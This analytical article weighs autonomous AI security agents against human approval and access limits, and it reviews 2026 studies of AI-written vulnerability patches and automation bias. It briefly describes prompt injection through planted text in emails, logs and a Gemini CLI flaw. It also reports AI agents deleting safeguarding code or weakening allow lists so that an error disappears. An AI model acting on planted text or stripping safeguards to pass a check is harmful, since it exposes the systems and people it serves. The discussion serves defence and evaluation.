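One concern about access limits is upkeep. INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, describes "autonomy creep", in which people add permissions one at a time and nobody reviews what they allow in combination. A permission added for one workflow becomes available to every task the agent performs. An agent allowed to read customer records and send email can leak those records by email, even if each permission was sensible when someone granted it. Access limits therefore still depend on human judgement, but people exercise it earlier, when they write the list of permissions, and a mistake lasts until someone reviews the list.

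### AI acts alone where waiting is costly or mistakes are cheap

Security systems have long acted on their own. Firewalls block traffic automatically, and for years other tools have run fixed sequences of steps in response to particular alerts. Sasha Slankamenac starts from this point in *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (Gibson, 2026). He leads AI work at the company Dariel, so he has an interest in AI adoption. He says generative AI adds the ability to gather evidence from several sources and choose between possible actions.

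Slankamenac's principle is to automate according to consequence. An agent may gather evidence or isolate a single laptop with little or no approval, because those steps affect little and are easy to undo. It should have less authority over steps that are harder to reverse, reach further or change who has access to what, and some steps should be off limits entirely. He sorts steps much as the agencies do, but differs from them on the minor, reversible ones, where he sees requiring approval as a drawback. He points out that an organisation can automate a whole investigation and then leave the response waiting for one person.

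He also says business leaders should identify which processes can tolerate immediate action, accepting that perhaps 1% or 2% of those actions will be false positives that someone has to reverse by hand. Those figures are a tolerance, not a measured error rate. At those rates, a company whose agent isolates 50 laptops a month would wrongly isolate one every month or two. Most companies could accept that, but the same rates would be harder to accept for payment accounts.

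Other supporters base their case on the speed of attacks. Rik Ferguson of Forescout, a security vendor, argued in Computer Weekly that defenders still assume they have time to validate, escalate and decide. Taking that time becomes a weakness when an attacker's software can find a flaw, exploit it and move through the network without waiting for anyone. In *Assume Autonomy* (2026), he later asks security leaders to rethink oversight and recovery as well as authority. BizTechReports' *Machine-Speed Cyber Warfare Forces Shift Beyond Human-in-the-Loop Security Models* (2026), which sets out the views of another vendor, Holocron Security, goes further, concluding that ranking alerts faster doesn't solve the problem because a person must still approve the response.

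Curt Aubley, the chief executive of the vendor Sevii, would give AI the most authority. Aubley's (2026) article in *Autonomous AI Defense* is subtitled "It's Time to Take AI Off the Leash", and in a column for SC Media, Aubley argues that defenders should respond to AI attacks at machine speed "without a human in the loop". Aubley still calls these systems "human-guided", so people presumably set the goals and the rules, though they don't approve each response.

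The volume of alerts is another argument for giving AI more authority. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reported a survey by Dropzone AI, a vendor of AI for security operations, in which 55% of alerts were never investigated and only 2% of organisations fully investigated every alert. For many alerts, then, the alternative to investigation by AI is no investigation. This is a good reason to let AI investigate alone, but a weaker reason to let it make changes alone, since a team benefits from investigating more alerts even if a person still approves the response.

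#### Rollback, logs and a period of trial

Letting an agent act alone is much safer if the system can reverse its changes automatically. The system saves the old setting, makes the change, and starts a timer. If a test fails, or nobody confirms the change before the timer runs out, the system restores the old setting. Network engineers have long used a version of this when changing a router they can reach only through that same router, so that a bad command doesn't lock them out for good. Rollback restores settings, but it can't undo everything that happened in the meantime, such as a thief copying data that the change exposed.

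Logs let people find errors that tests didn't cover. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend recording which tools an agent used, what information it retrieved and what it did, and storing the records where the agent cannot write to them. They also concede that the logs of AI agents are large, repetitive and hard to read. An agent can produce far more records than its supervisor will read, so somebody has to decide which actions trigger a review.

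Supporters also want agents to earn authority gradually. NullRabbit Labs' *Earned Autonomy* states, "Authority must be demonstrated before it is exercised." An organisation might first have an agent propose steps while people work as before, and compare its proposals with what they do. It might then let the agent act with approval, and later act alone on one kind of step. The agencies recommend a similar progression and would take authority back after failures.

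The length of the trial depends on the error rate the team wants to rule out and how often the agent proposes the step. As with the survey's 35%, an agent with error rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of making no errors in n proposals. The team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below p once n flawless proposals bring that chance down to 5%. This takes about 150 proposals for Slankamenac's 2% and about 300 for 1%. A busy team could collect those within months for a common step such as isolating a laptop, but if the agent proposes a step only twice a year, even 150 proposals would take 75 years.

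The calculation assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, but attackers have a strong incentive to make them different. In *On Earned Autonomy*, the paper behind the NullRabbit framework, Morley (2026) accepts that machines already act alone against threats that match known categories, and says the problem lies with threats that don't. Slankamenac similarly warns that an attacker who can put text in the emails, logs or web pages an agent reads may be able to push it towards a particular action. For instance, an attacker could try to make a defensive agent shut down healthy machines.

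Two objections come from people who know the speed argument well. Eric Doerr, chief product officer of the vendor Tenable, agrees that manual defence can't keep up, but asks in TechNadu's *Vulnerabilities Can Be Found in Minutes* what happens if an autonomous system accidentally takes down a production database while trying to fix a flaw. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), the blogger who stopped WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself from machine to machine in 2017, argues that attacks moved this fast long before AI and that none of the defences that prevent them requires AI. That seems right about worms, since segmentation can stop one from spreading without a person or machine making a decision at the time. It is less clear that the argument covers an attacker who logs in with a stolen password and behaves like an employee, because somebody then has to work out what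 is going on.

### A supplier's connection

Suppose a food distributor's refrigerated warehouse depends on a control server. A supplier maintains the server from its own office, using a remote-access program that lets its technicians see and operate the server's screen. The distributor's firewall accepts these connections only from the supplier's internet address. When the supplier moves office, its address changes and the firewall blocks the connection. An engineer at the distributor asks an AI assistant to restore the supplier's access.

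The assistant finds that the firewall is rejecting the connection and proposes opening the remote-access port (the numbered entrance the program communicates through) to every address on the internet. This would work immediately, but it would also let anyone try passwords on the server that keeps the food cold. The better fix is to replace the supplier's old address with the new one, but the assistant doesn't have the new address and nobody told it to ask.

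If the company requires human approval for firewall changes, the proposal goes to a network administrator. If the screen shows the old rule beside the new one, with a single permitted address replaced by "any", the administrator will probably notice, phone the supplier for its new address and edit the rule, which delays the supplier by half an hour. If the screen shows only "Restore supplier access" and a paragraph of confident explanation, the administrator may well approve the mistake. Requiring approval also means that a supplier locked out at two in the morning has to wait if the administrator is asleep.

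Access limits would stop the same proposal without anyone reading it. The assistant has its own account, which can change the address in a supplier's rule only to one on an approved list. "Any" is not on the list, so the firewall's management software rejects the change. The account also has no permission to install a different remote-access program instead. But the supplier is still locked out, and the change would have gone through if the account had been allowed to edit supplier rules without a limit on addresses.

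A bigger gap is that the engineer can read the assistant's suggestion, think it sounds reasonable, and type it in by hand. The limits apply only to the assistant's account, so they don't stop the change. The same goes for the recommendations behind Illumio's 35%. Segmentation would still help, because an intruder who got into the control server couldn't easily go on to the payroll system, but the frozen fish could still be lost.

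If the assistant may act alone on easily reversed steps, the outcome depends on who decides which steps qualify. A careless policy would class opening a port as reversible, because deleting the firewall rule takes seconds. The assistant opens the port, confirms that the supplier can log in and closes the ticket. Automatic rollback doesn't help, because the test checks only for a working connection, so it passes. If someone guesses a password three nights later, deleting the rule closes the port but doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

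Slankamenac's version of the policy would have caught this, because opening the port changes who has access and affects far more than one machine. The argument from speed does not apply, because nobody was attacking the distributor when the supplier moved office. A trial period might not have revealed the problem, since the assistant could have made 300 correct changes for suppliers whose new addresses it knew.

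Autonomous action would be useful during the intrusion itself. At three in the morning, an agent could cut the control server off from the network within seconds of a suspicious login, before a human approver could respond. Whether the agent should do this depends on whether the refrigeration keeps running when the server is offline. If it does, isolation does little harm and is easily reversed, but if it doesn't, the agent might spoil the contents of the warehouse in response to a supplier technician working late. Logs don't show whether the refrigeration depends on the server, so someone who knows the warehouse has to write that down beforehand.

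### Combining the views, and where they part

The distributor could set different rules for different actions. It could forbid the assistant to open anything to the whole internet, require approval for a new supplier address, and let the assistant restore a known address by itself. Lenny Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a template for setting such rules, separates authority (what an agent may do) from autonomy (how independently it may do it). The two can vary independently, so an agent could have wide authority but need approval for every action. Nandakumara and Scott are mostly concerned with authority, while Aubley and the agencies disagree mainly about autonomy. Slankamenac's policy and the agencies' guidance address both.

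That leaves the question of which steps go where, and much of it is factual. Let p be the chance that a proposed step is wrong, r the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong one, and H the harm if it takes effect. Let D be the cost of delaying a correct step and R the cost of the reviewer's time. Leaving aside reviewers who reject good steps, approval is worthwhile when

p × r × H > (1 − p) × D + R

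Suppose p is 2% and r is 80%, both invented figures. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs £200, approval prevents an average loss of £3.20 per step, less than the roughly £8 that ten minutes of an analyst's time might cost. Slankamenac's policy is therefore better in this case, even if delay costs nothing. If wrongly opening a port costs an average of £500,000, approval prevents an average loss of £8,000 per step, and the company should wait for approval unless the delay costs about that much.

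People who accept the formula can still disagree about every number in it. Illumio's survey doesn't give the error rate, p. If reviewers approve almost everything, r is close to zero and requiring approval mostly adds delay, whatever the agencies intended. Ferguson and Aubley believe that D is very large during an attack, while MalwareTech would say that ordinary defences can keep it small. H depends on whether access limits hold. If they do, a wrong step can't reach much, and Nandakumara's list matters more than a careful reviewer or a fast agent. If the list is out of date or too broad, the company may have greatly underestimated H when it decided which steps were safe to delegate.

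## How often AI security advice is wrong when it is tested

Experiments can measure p, the chance that a step proposed by AI is wrong, which Illumio's survey can't. Researchers give a model a security problem whose solution they already know, then check what it proposes. The most detailed experiments of 2026 use patches, which are code changes meant to remove a vulnerability (a flaw attackers can use). An AI-written patch is a recommendation until someone adds it to the program, and it is easier to score than most advice because researchers can run the patched program and attack it.

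### 1Password's experiment and the reply

1Password, which makes a password manager, asked two leading models to patch six recently disclosed flaws. According to the company's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), published on 6 August and updated in October, 26.0% of the patches closed the flaw without materially changing how the application behaved. Another 20.1% closed it but changed something unrelated, for instance by rejecting valid input along with malicious input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

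The models were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each wrote 540 patches per flaw, 20 for every combination of nine prompts and three ways of working. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the original paper by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, describes the three ways as a single attempt, repeated attempts with a checking tool, and free exploration. Some prompts contained accurate information about the flaw and some deliberately did not. The models wrote 6,480 patches in total, and the researchers excluded 400 of them because the model seemed to have looked up the real fix.

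The six flaws were chosen to be hard to fix. All were in widely used open-source software, including the Linux kernel and Google Chrome, and the maintainers had to change several files, functions or code paths to fix each one. The earliest was made public on 26 March 2026, so the models had probably not seen the answers in training.

Many readers never learned how hard the six tested flaws were. CyberScoop's headline, *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*, and TechRadar's, *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, both refer to AI-generated patches in general. A model that fixes 31% of flaws this hard could still fix most of a company's flaws. If a tenth of them were this hard and the model fixed 90% of the rest (an invented figure), it would fix about 84% overall.

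Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, replied on 15 September that the benchmark was misleading. According to Wheeler's summary of the reply in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or prohibited testing, and 1Password used only the default reasoning settings, not the highest available. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the exploit 1Password supplied. Wheeler doesn't explain how Trail of Bits arrived at 3,067, about half the number 1Password graded.

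1Password deliberately included wrong instructions to test what happens when a developer misdiagnoses a flaw and passes the mistake on to the model, which surely happens in practice. Including the results from those prompts in a headline average is harder to defend, because the average then depends on how many bad prompts the researchers decided to write.

How much this matters depends on which of 1Password's figures is right. The October update gives a clean-fix rate of 31% when the models received only correct guidance, just 5 points above the overall average. But TechRadar's August article reported 65% with correct guidance, and so did flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post by Davi Ottenheimer. The update doesn't explain the difference, and the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. If 65% is the better figure for complete fixes, the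 models repaired most of these hard flaws when given correct guidance, and Trail of Bits' complaint about the prompts is strong.

The ban on testing is realistic for an employee who asks a chatbot for a fix and pastes in the answer, but not for a coding agent, which can normally run the program it has just changed. ChatGPT ran at medium reasoning effort and Claude at high. More effort would presumably have helped, but how much can't be determined from 1Password's data. The company has since written that, according to feedback, its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce.

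Trail of Bits has a stake in the argument. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a partnership with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software, which produced 64 proposed code changes in the first week. In their paper, Mierczuk and colleagues used two of the project's patches as a case study in the limits of AI patching. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, pointed out that Trail of Bits was the most recent former employer of everyone who wrote the paper, and that Hussain had worked there too. Hussain criticized the paper for claiming there was very little earlier work on the subject without citing obvious examples such as Meta's AutoPatchBench.

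### Blocking one exploit and fixing the flaw

The 86% and the 26% can both be correct because they measure different things. An exploit is an input that triggers a flaw, such as a file crafted to crash a program. A patch can block that file and still let through a slightly different one. A full fix has to block every input that triggers the flaw and still let the program handle ordinary input properly. Wheeler calls the 86% "far too generous" as a measure of repair, and writes that Trail of Bits' review also shows this.

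One of 1Password's six flaws was in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, where malicious text could reach a component that would run it as code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text. This may stop the sample attack, but an attacker can look for a version that doesn't need those characters. The proper fix is to replace the component with a restricted one that can't run dangerous commands. 1Password counted 46.1% of all patches as closing the flaw, but more than a third of those were fragile in this way, so fewer than 31% of all patches closed it robustly.

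*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a Ruby program calls a function with up to 14 arguments (values passed to it), mruby's compiler stores them separately. With 15 or more, it should pack them into a list. In one type of call, two extra values count towards the total, so packing should start at 13 ordinary arguments. The compiler mistakenly started at 14, so it left exactly 13 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program counted 15 and expected a list, so it treated an ordinary value as the location of a list, read memory it should not have touched, and crashed.

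The developers corrected the number in the compiler. The AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash that the value was a list. This stopped the supplied exploit, which used text strings, but the same mistake still caused bad memory reads in a similar operation on arrays. The patch also failed when the first argument happened to be a list. That argument passed the check, and mruby unpacked it as though it contained all the arguments, so the program carried on with the wrong values and gave no error.

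Shen and colleagues built their benchmark to catch patches like this one. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. In an older benchmark, they found that about 25% of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' published fixes, which suggests that the models had memorized them. To prevent this, they moved old flaws into newer versions of the same software and rewrote the surrounding code. They also chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so an agent couldn't find the cause just by reading the report.

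Each patch went through two kinds of test. The patched program had to survive every variation on the original exploit, typically more than 30 per flaw. It also had to match the output of a correctly repaired copy on harmless inputs and pass the project's own tests. Across 11 agents, an average of 83.1% of patches stopped the original exploit, but only 45.3% passed every test. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 97.2% of the original exploits and solved 59.2% of the tasks. None of the agents solved 67 of the 213 tasks.

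The 83.1% is close to Trail of Bits' 86%, although the flaws, agents and researchers were different. The results suggest that agents can usually stop a specific attack even when they don't fix the flaw that allowed it. A company that tested AI patches only by rerunning the original exploit would have accepted nearly all of the best agent's patches, including about 38 wrong ones in every 100.

Even a patch that passes the stricter test may not fully fix the flaw. When Shen and colleagues checked passing Codex patches by hand, 7.1% left part of the root cause in place. If that rate holds for all passing patches, Codex's true score is about 55%. Money was not the main obstacle, since raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

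### Errors in the scoring, and the missing human comparison

Unlike PatchBench, 1Password did not compare patches with a correctly repaired program. Claude and ChatGPT graded their own patches and each other's, and the researchers averaged the grades. According to flyingpenguin, the paper reports that these grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. If the reviewed patches were representative and the humans were always right, the grades were wrong for about 34% of patches, and the true clean-fix rate could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 60%. The range may be narrower, because the researchers used disagreements between the two models to choose which patches to review, and those patches are probably the hardest to grade.

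The grading errors that flyingpenguin describes make the models look better than they were. For the Linux flaw, known as Copy Fail, the graders treated the maintainers' first fix as the correct answer. That fix had its own bug, which the maintainers corrected in their next change. The same bug appeared in 248 of the AI patches, and the graders caught it in only 24. 1Password's paper reported new vulnerabilities in 4.5% of all patches, or about 274. Adding the 224 missed cases raises this to about 8%. For the Chrome flaw, roughly 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the problem elsewhere in the code, and the graders passed many of them as clean.

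The blog post calls 1Password's report false, but its evidence about grading suggests that the true clean-fix rate is lower than 26%. Trail of Bits' complaints about prompts and settings, which could also be right, suggest that the models could have scored higher under better conditions.

1Password did not give the same tasks to human programmers. Its 26% should not be judged against 100%, because people write faulty patches too. The Linux maintainers got Copy Fail wrong the first time, and flyingpenguin notes that the maintainers of freenginx, another program in the paper, released a fix that let an attacker crash it. Shen and colleagues found that some of the official security fixes they checked did not remove the root cause. Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, reported that a growing share of fixes later turn out to be incomplete or open to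 bypass. These examples and studies don't show whether a competent human would have scored 30% or 90% on 1Password's six flaws.

### Differences between models and tasks

Newer models do better on the same tasks. Shen and colleagues ran several models inside OpenHands, an open-source program that lets a model edit and run code. GPT-5 solved 42.3% of the tasks and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.2%. The two models stopped nearly the same share of the original exploits, 96.2% and 98.1%, so testing only against those exploits would have hidden nearly all of the improvement.

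Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* found a similar trend. The team, which competed in a US government contest for automated security tools, tested 10 agent set-ups on 63 crashes and checked the patches by hand. The best set-up correctly patched about 71% of the crashes, compared with about 52% for a 2025 baseline. The team ran each set-up only once, and with so few crashes, the 71% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

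| Test | What it covered | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | Two models, six complex flaws | Flaw closed, behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| Trail of Bits, as reported by Wheeler | 3,067 patches | Supplied exploit blocked | 86% |
| Shen and colleagues | 11 agents, 213 tasks | Supplied exploit blocked | 83.1% on average |
| Shen and colleagues | The same patches | Related exploits blocked, behaviour correct | 45.3% on average, 59.2% for the best agent |
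| Team Atlanta | 10 agent set-ups, 63 crashes | Correct on manual review | About 71% for the best set-up |

The choice of tasks affects the results at least as much as the choice of model. 1Password deliberately looked for difficult flaws, as did Shen and colleagues. But *cve bench*, a test on recent flaws in Python software, left out fixes that needed major restructuring, which made its tasks more compact than average. Wheeler thinks AI can be especially good at repairs to a single line or a few neighbouring lines, once someone has told it what to fix.

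CyberScoop noted that 1Password had not tested newer models. Stronger models have come out since these experiments, so current success rates on the same tasks are probably higher. The rates in the table are far from the error rates of 0.04% to 4% that would produce Illumio's 35%, but they could both be accurate. Much of the advice security teams receive concerns easier tasks than repairing the Linux kernel, and respondents could only report the errors they noticed.

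### Advice on components, abuse and cloud permissions

Programmers also ask AI which ready-made software components to use. In November, the security company CleanStart reported that only 20% of tested AI suggestions were both valid and free of known vulnerabilities (Mitchell, 2026, *Study warns AI software recommendations hide growing risk*). An invalid suggestion is presumably one for a component or version that doesn't exist. That would normally only cause an error, but an attacker who guesses the invented name can publish a malicious component under it.

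CleanStart drew on published research rather than running this test itself, and Mitchell's article doesn't name the study behind the 20%, its date or the models tested. The figure is therefore weak evidence about current models, even though the report is recent. It also combines components with known flaws and malicious components, which differ in seriousness. A flawed component may be harmless in a program that never uses the faulty part, while a malicious one can do damage as soon as someone installs it.

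People also make poor choices of components. CleanStart found that about 95% of the vulnerable component downloads it reviewed from 2024 had a fixed version available at the time. The figure covers only vulnerable downloads, but it shows that developers and their tools often pick a flawed version when a better one exists. A fair test would compare AI suggestions with the components developers choose without AI.

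Security advice can also put a person in physical danger. Researchers at New York University studied chatbot advice for people facing technology-facilitated abuse, such as spyware on a phone, an ex-partner tracking their location or an abuser controlling their accounts. NYU Tandon's *AI Chatbots Often Give Unsafe or Incomplete Advice to Survivors* states the finding in its title. The finding can't go in the same table as the patching results because "often" is not a rate.

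Such advice is also harder to score, because a technically correct step may be dangerous. The usual advice is to remove spyware immediately, but an abuser who sees the tracking stop may become violent, as may one who is locked out of a shared account. Removing the software may also destroy evidence that the victim needs. A good answer would ask about the person's safety first, but it would earn no credit for this on a test that scores only technical accuracy.

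None of these experiments had a model write firewall rules, set cloud permissions or direct the response to an intrusion, so their percentages can't be used as p for those jobs. A firewall change may be only one line long, which makes it easier than a patch across several files, but choosing the right line may depend on facts about the company that no model has been given.

A benchmark from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, comes closer to the problem of permissions. It gives models code that looks vulnerable, together with the infrastructure around it, and they have to work out whether the danger is real. In some cases, an access rule makes the weakness harmless by preventing an attacker from gaining extra privileges. The samples are new, so models can't have memorised them, and several reviewers checked each label without seeing one another's answers. Security teams need to diagnose weaknesses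 every day, but that is a different task from recommending a change.

### Where bad advice comes from

The best-tested cause of bad advice is wrong information from the person asking. 1Password gave the same models the same flaws with different guidance, and the clean-fix rate was 31% when the guidance was correct and 15% when it was wrong about the cause or the fix. The graders' mistakes make the exact figures uncertain, but even flyingpenguin accepts that the effect was large. A model that follows an engineer's mistaken guidance may therefore give worse advice than one that investigates from scratch.

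Experimental evidence also supports outdated information as a cause. A model learns from data collected up to a certain date, so it may recommend a version of a component in which someone has since found a flaw. Mitchell reports that giving models live data from component registries cut high- and critical-risk recommendations by roughly 70%. As with the 20% figure, Mitchell doesn't identify the models. The live data may also have helped in other ways, such as by showing the models which components exist.

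Researchers have also tested the effects of misleading text, but mostly on what agents do rather than what they recommend. 1Password built an earlier benchmark in which models face phishing attacks while scanning an inbox or filling in login details. After models were given a short written course on phishing, the most improved model was 59.9% more likely to detect and avoid an attack. The danger also exists outside benchmarks. One of the six flaws in the patching study was in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI tool. It let an attacker use planted text to get around a trust check and run code, and it had the maximum severity score of 10.0. Planted text could plausibly distort a security assistant's recommendations too, much as Slankamenac warned.

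Researchers have observed AI tools removing a safeguard to make an error go away, but they have not isolated why. In one PatchBench task, an agent called Buttercup had to fix a crash in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic. It deleted all the code that extracted information about encrypted connections. The crash stopped, but any security tool relying on that information would have lost it. In 1Password's experiment, some patches replaced an allow list with a weaker deny list.

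A likely explanation is that the agent can easily check whether the error is gone, but not whether the program is still safe. Agents tend to work where the error appears. Shen and colleagues studied 92 flaws from an older benchmark whose real fix lay outside the functions in the crash report. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol still changed the functions in the report 64% of the time. The assistant that proposed opening the food distributor's server to the whole internet would have made the same kind of mistake, since the supplier's failed connection was the only error it could see. To test this explanation, researchers would have to change what the agent can check and see whether it stops deleting safeguards.

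Much of the bad advice that companies receive probably arises because the AI lacks information about their systems, but the evidence for this is weaker. Wheeler thinks AI is poor at applying specific local context but cites no test of this. The patching experiments can't show whether this is true, because the agents had the full code of the program they were repairing. The right advice about the payment account and the warehouse server depended on such local information. A more capable model could request it before recommending a change, but would still need someone who knows it.

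## What human approval catches and what it costs

Human approval is worthwhile only if the approver notices a fair share of the bad steps. That share, r in the formula for when to require approval, is harder to measure than an AI's error rate. Researchers have to mix bad advice with good, give both to professionals in the field, and count how much of the bad advice they approve. Security staff are busy and expensive, and the clearest measurements come from other kinds of work.

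### Programmers and security analysts

The concern that people trust AI-written code too much dates from the early coding assistants. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes two of the older experiments. In one, about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for high-risk scenarios contained exploitable vulnerabilities. In the other, published by Perry and colleagues in 2023, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than a control group but were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistants in both experiments are several generations old, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to current tools. The finding about overconfidence may still hold, because it concerns the people using the tools.

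By at least one measure, current AI agents write more reliable code than people do. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) used fuzz testing, which feeds programs random input, to compare programs that agents wrote under a programmer's direction with release-quality human versions. The agents' programs failed less often. But fuzz testing mostly finds crashes, so it can miss other flaws, such as one that shows a customer another customer's bills.

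*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) studied the programmers instead, through interviews with 15 professional software engineers and observation of them doing security-related tasks with AI assistants. Programmers have traditionally thought about security while writing code, but these engineers tended to leave it until they reviewed what the AI had written. The assistants left out security measures unless explicitly asked for them. Reviewers therefore have more to catch than they used to. Years of experience did not reliably predict how well the engineers handled security, so making the most senior person the approver does not guarantee a better review. A sample of 15 is enough to show the habit of leaving security until review, but not to measure what share of errors it lets through.

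*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion in a working security operations centre, where analysts chose which alerts to bring to it. Its reasoning influenced the analysts, so the researchers did not treat them as independent judges of whether it was right. The researchers suggest hiring outside analysts to redo some of the cases. Companies should be just as careful with their own figures, because a 95% acceptance rate could mean that the tool is right 95% of the time or that analysts have stopped checking its recommendations.

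Two studies with tighter designs don't give a value for r either. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), participants separated real alerts from false ones using AI recommendations and four styles of explanation, and software logged each time they changed their minds after reading an explanation. The recommendations came from a fixed template, so the study could compare the explanations fairly, but it didn't closely reproduce the mistakes a real product makes. *ContextBuddy* (2025) used simulated analysts, who did better with AI suggestions than alone, even when they accepted suggestions at random. In some set-ups, though, they did harm by adopting any suggestion that made them more confident.

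### Automation bias outside security

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) comes closest to measuring r. It compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public on identification tasks where an AI system's advice was sometimes wrong. In the researchers' model, the estimated chance of following wrong advice on the easy tasks was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, which means they resisted about 92% and 82% of it, respectively. A background in AI made no detectable difference.

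Those figures are probably close to the best that approval can do, because on an easy task people can usually see the answer without help. A network administrator can easily judge a change that replaces one permitted address with "any", but would find it much harder to judge a patch spread over several files or a firewall change that depends on what some forgotten server does.

A medical experiment shows that advice can also turn a correct judgement into a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer from above to below 25%, or the reverse, to match the AI's. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. The difference could be chance (67 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly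 about a third of the time), but the AI did not improve the experts' decisions by much.

The paper reports automation bias in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include every case where the AI was right or agreed with the expert. Someone relying on experts as a check would need to know how often they deferred to the AI when it contradicted their correct judgement. If there were 100 such cases, for example, that rate would be 38%. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

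The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Many approval screens also make rejecting harder than accepting, because accepting takes one click, while rejecting means writing a reason and answering the engineer who wanted the change. A company could make accepting harder instead for the steps that matter most. *AI Security 2026* (2026), a report by the British security company Sophos, recommends requiring cryptographic confirmation from a person for irreversible operations, because an agent could simulate a click on an ordinary OK button. The extra work might also make the person read the request.

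### Goldfarb's warning about skills

Reviewers can catch only what they know how to recognise, and that skill may decline. In *Is AI Making Us Worse at Cybersecurity?*, an opinion piece for the trade site SecurityWeek, Goldfarb (2026) argues that overreliance on AI could erode the creativity, clear communication and critical thinking that security teams need when there is no playbook. Human approval ought to be most useful in those cases. An analyst who has spent two years accepting an AI's plans for containing intruders may struggle to write one when an attack is new to the AI.

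This is a prediction, and none of the studies above was designed to test it. The 15 engineers who left security until the review stage fit Goldfarb's account, but they may only have changed the order of their work and still be able to write secure code unaided. A test would follow analysts for a year or more and compare their unaided work before and after, with a control group that didn't use AI. If Goldfarb is right, r declines gradually, and a company that measured it only once would keep relying on an outdated figure. Having analysts handle some cases without AI would be an easy precaution, and it would also show whether they still can.

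### How long an attacker needs

Approval delays good steps as well as bad ones, and during an attack the delay gives the intruder more time. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) analyses 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, most of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Intruders took a median of 3.4 hours after getting in to target Active Directory, the system that controls who can log in to what on many company networks. They went undetected for a median of three days. When they stole data, it was a little over three days after the attack began and less than two hours before anyone detected them.

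Ten minutes for an approver to read a request adds about 0.2% to a three-day delay. In the typical Sophos case, then, earlier detection would have saved far more time than removing the approver. The argument for letting AI act alone is strongest at companies that already detect intrusions quickly, because the approver may be the slowest part of the response.

Approval within ten minutes is possible only if somebody is awake to give it. In Sophos' cases, 88% of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for payment) went off outside business hours. Attacks at random times would put that figure at about 70%, because 70% of the week falls outside 8am to 6pm on weekdays. But if a company's only approver works those hours, a request that arrives at a random time waits almost 14 hours on average, and one that arrives just after six on a Friday waits 62. Both waits are long enough for an intruder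 who needs 3.4 hours to finish first.

The company can fix this by letting an agent isolate machines at night, or by paying someone to be on call. The median time to detection was two days for customers whose systems Sophos' staff were already monitoring, and five days for those who called in its emergency team. The two groups had different kinds of attack, so monitoring may not explain the whole gap.

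The approver's decision is often a small part of the wait. *AI Security 2026* gives an example in which AI recommends containment within minutes, but the customer's process then requires a change ticket and a maintenance window, and takes up to 48 hours. That company could keep its human approver and still respond many times faster by letting the approver act on the recommendation directly.

The times below measure different things, so subtracting one from another would be wrong, but they show the scale.

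| What the figure measures | Time | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder's first spread to another system, on average | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike, a security company |
| An alert's wait before anyone assesses it, on average | 56 minutes | Prophet Security, a vendor of AI for security operations |
| From first targeting a victim to privileged access, in several cases | Under 3 hours | Microsoft |
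| From entry to going after Active Directory, median | 3.4 hours | Sophos |
| From the start of an attack to its detection, median | 3 days | Sophos |

Both of the shortest times come from Prophet Security's *AI SOC Statistics*. Together they suggest that many intruders have already moved on by the time an analyst opens the first alert, whether or not anyone then has to approve the response. The 56-minute figure comes from the company's own survey, and the company sells a product meant to reduce such delays.

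Sophos' figure of 3.4 hours may already be too high. In its cases up to October 2025, the company could verify only one in which an attacker had used generative AI, to make a fake video that the victim reported at once. In July 2026, its *AI Security 2026* called the year an inflection point and described attackers who used AI agents to do weeks of development in days.

### The ConnectWise attack

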